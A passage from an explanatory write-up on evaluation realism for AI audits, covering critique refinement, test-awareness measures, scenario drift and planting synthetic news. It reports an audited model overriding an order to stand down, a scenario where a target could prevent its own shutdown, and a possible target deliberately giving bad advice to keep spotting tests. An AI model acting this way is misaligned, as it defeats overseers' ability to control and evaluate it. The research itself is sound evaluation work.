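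The rate also depends on the real transcripts in the comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge the ones with harmful requests to be tests. Even a perfect simulation of a harmful request would therefore score below 50% against ordinary conversations.

### How critique refinement works

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, call their method critique refinement. It repeats these steps for everything the auditor does:

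1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the result of a search.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation so far and the draft, and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions. Its prompt says that one comes from real use and the other from a test, although both are synthetic, and asks which is which.
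5. The version that looks more genuine goes back to step 2 for another round.
6. Several chains like this run in parallel from different drafts. Their winners meet in a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the overall winner.

The main version runs four chains with two revisions each. Each action takes at least 31 model calls (seven per chain and three for the tournament), compared with one in ordinary Petri.

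Revising a draft improves realism more than generating extra drafts. In audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of revision in a single chain raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%, but choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. Ahlqvist and colleagues think this is because each critique identifies something to fix, while a new draft comes from the same auditor with the same tendencies. If the same is true of news, revising one article several times will improve realism more than generating eight and keeping the best.

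### Results on 149 scenarios

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the main version on 149 seed instructions and four targets. Each target judged its own audits against 40 real transcripts. Half of the transcripts were coding sessions, and the rest were conversations that involved misuse or a user in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

| Target | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
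| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The rate rose for every target but stayed well below 50%. Opus 4.8 still recognised the audit in 93% of pairs. An earlier version of the method reached 83% with Haiku 4.5, 35% with Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with Opus 4.7, so gains will probably be small with the strongest models.

The researchers also tried longer audits that used a similar amount of computing and let the auditor go back and try other approaches. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement in the same comparison. The attempts were also several times longer than ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognise.

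### Volunteered and prompted awareness

The realism win rate measures prompted awareness, because the judge is told that one of the transcripts is a test. In a real evaluation, nobody asks the target whether it is being tested, so the evaluator can only count how often the target raises the possibility unprompted.

These measures can rank models differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's case study, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 volunteered a suspicion that it was being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Opus was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate in some settings. Counting only volunteered remarks would have made Opus seem easier to fool.

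An evaluator may also miss a model's unprompted remarks about being tested if they can't read all of its reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning. These remarks don't always affect what a model does, either. The models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned as if the scenario were real.

Prompted awareness has the opposite weakness, because asking the question can itself make a model suspicious. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts one at a time, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the volunteered rate as a lower bound on awareness and the prompted rate as probably closer to an upper bound. Critique refinement also reduced volunteered awareness for all four targets, although GPT-5.5 had shown so little beforehand that its reduction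 is uncertain.

Neither measure shows whether the target believes a news story, so the evaluator still needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

### Scenarios drift from their purpose

Real use is mostly uneventful, so making a scenario more realistic tends to remove what the evaluator wanted to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two models score how faithfully each audit followed its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other targets.

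The critic caused the steeper fall. The researchers took ten seeds that were prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the target, the critic or the model that chooses between versions, one role at a time. The audits went back to testing what they were meant to test only when Opus was the critic. Opus mentioned the seed's specific goal in about 49% of its critiques, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

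In one scenario, the target model, GPT-5.5, monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it finds that the plant has under-reported its emissions, alerts the regulator and later overrides an order to stand down. In the refined audit, emissions stay within the permit, the manager is available and nobody orders the model to stand down. GPT-5.5 raises one alert through the authorised channel and leaves the other decisions to management. It seems better behaved in the refined audit, but that audit leaves out the situation that provoked its earlier actions.

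Changes in behaviour under critique refinement are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 behaved less badly on average, and the other three targets behaved worse. GPT-5.5 may have improved mainly because the refined scenarios provoked it less, so the result doesn't show that it behaves better when it thinks a situation is real.

Drift doesn't explain the whole gain in realism, because win rates also rose on the scenarios that kept to their purpose, which scored at most half a point out of ten below those of ordinary Petri.

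Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an earlier, simpler filter with a similar problem. A classifier flags implausible actions by the auditor and requests a rewrite. Together with edited seed instructions, it reduced Claude models' volunteered awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also delayed the opportunities to misbehave and surrounded them with mundane material, and some targets missed or ignored them.

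### Matching the software of real use

The software around a conversation can also reveal that it is a test. Coding models usually work inside a program that supplies a system prompt, tools and automatic reminders. In an ordinary audit, Petri makes up all three. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on, runs the target inside the real program instead.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. Dish raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Three other targets gained one or two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Combining Dish with four rounds of critique gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. Dish alone did not reduce volunteered awareness.

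Kissane and colleagues got a larger gain by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. The average win rate across their 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often. The same material helped little in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate there stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real material then raised it only to 19.3%.

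Making one part of a conversation more realistic may not be enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a prompt-writing tool made the user's first message more realistic but not the audit as a whole. An evaluator who plants news should therefore copy the format of a real search tool's output, including adverts and half-relevant results, before revising the article's prose many times.

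### The loop applied to an interest rate story

No known study has used critique refinement on future news. This illustration is untested, and everything in it is invented.

Suppose the target is using a search tool to help a user choose a mortgage. One search result is an article reporting that the central bank held its rate at 3.5% on 16 March 2028, after a jump in food prices delayed a cut the previous summer. A copy of the target reads the whole conversation, including the other search results, and criticises each version of the article.

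| Version | Headline and treatment | Criticism from the copy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | "Central bank holds rate at 3.5% in landmark decision", dated 16 March 2028 | A decision to change nothing is not a landmark |
| First revision | "Central bank holds rate at 3.5%", with three paragraphs on food prices | Readers would remember last summer's prices |
| Second revision | The same headline, with half a sentence on food prices | The date is later than any news it knows |
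| Third revision | "Central bank leaves rate unchanged", with no year | None |

Following the first two criticisms improves the article, but following the third removes the evidence that the year is 2028. The final version might therefore win every comparison and still be useless as test material.

To prevent this, the evaluator can set the bank, the date, the decision and the rate before the first draft, and have a script reject any revision that changes or omits them. Instructing the critic to preserve them is less reliable. Ahlqvist and colleagues told their critics to keep to the purpose of the audit, and this worked for most targets but not for GPT-5.5. The evaluator also has to check that the target uses the 3.5% when it answers the mortgage question, since an article can include every fact but put the rate where the target overlooks it.

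If the critic still flags the date after the other problems are fixed, the evaluator should check the target's false-alarm rate on real post-cutoff news before rewriting the article again.

The critic should give notes rather than replacement text, because otherwise the article may end up in the target's own prose. GPT-5.5 supplied a finished rewrite in 20% of its critiques. When Ahlqvist and colleagues told it to stop, the rewrites disappeared and the realism win rate hardly changed, at 10.5% compared with 8.8%. That test covered only ten scenarios.

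### When the critic is also the judge

A high score is less convincing if the same model chose the text and scored it. The revisions may exploit quirks in how that model answers the comparison question, without making the target less suspicious in a test without that question. The target could also deliberately give bad advice so that it can still recognise the test later. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

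Critique refinement still raised the win rate in the coding scenarios when GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus judged those of GPT-5.5. One of the researchers also rated the volunteered awareness in 65 transcripts, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Awareness was lower with critique refinement in 31 of 52 matched cases and higher in four. These results are good evidence that the improvement is not specific to one judge, although the researcher rated only transcripts that a model had already flagged.

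Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the score. In the longer audits of Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 25.8% when the researchers used the same real transcripts to choose it and to score it, but 17.6% when they scored it with separate transcripts. Ordinary Petri scored 8.9%, so about half of the apparent gain came from selecting attempts that scored well by chance. For Opus 4.8, the apparent gain disappeared. An evaluator who writes 50 articles and keeps the best five should therefore choose them with one set of real articles and score them with another.

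A synthetic text can also beat other synthetic texts without being closer to a real one. In a test on routine coding tasks, Opus 4.7 preferred Dish audits to ordinary Petri audits in 59% of direct comparisons. Against real sessions, however, Dish won 13.6% of the time and ordinary Petri 15.8%. The difference between those two rates may be chance, but the preference for Dish clearly didn't carry over to comparisons with real sessions. The final versions of a news article therefore need to be compared with real articles, because the loop compares only synthetic ones.

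For news dated 2028, the target score may be well below 50%, because the date alone could make even a journalist's article look suspicious. An evaluator can estimate the target by redating some real post-cutoff articles to 2028 and pairing them with other real articles that keep their original dates. If the redated articles win, for example, 30% of their pairs, a synthetic article that wins 28% is already about as convincing as a journalist's. More rounds of criticism would then mostly fit the article to the critic's biases.
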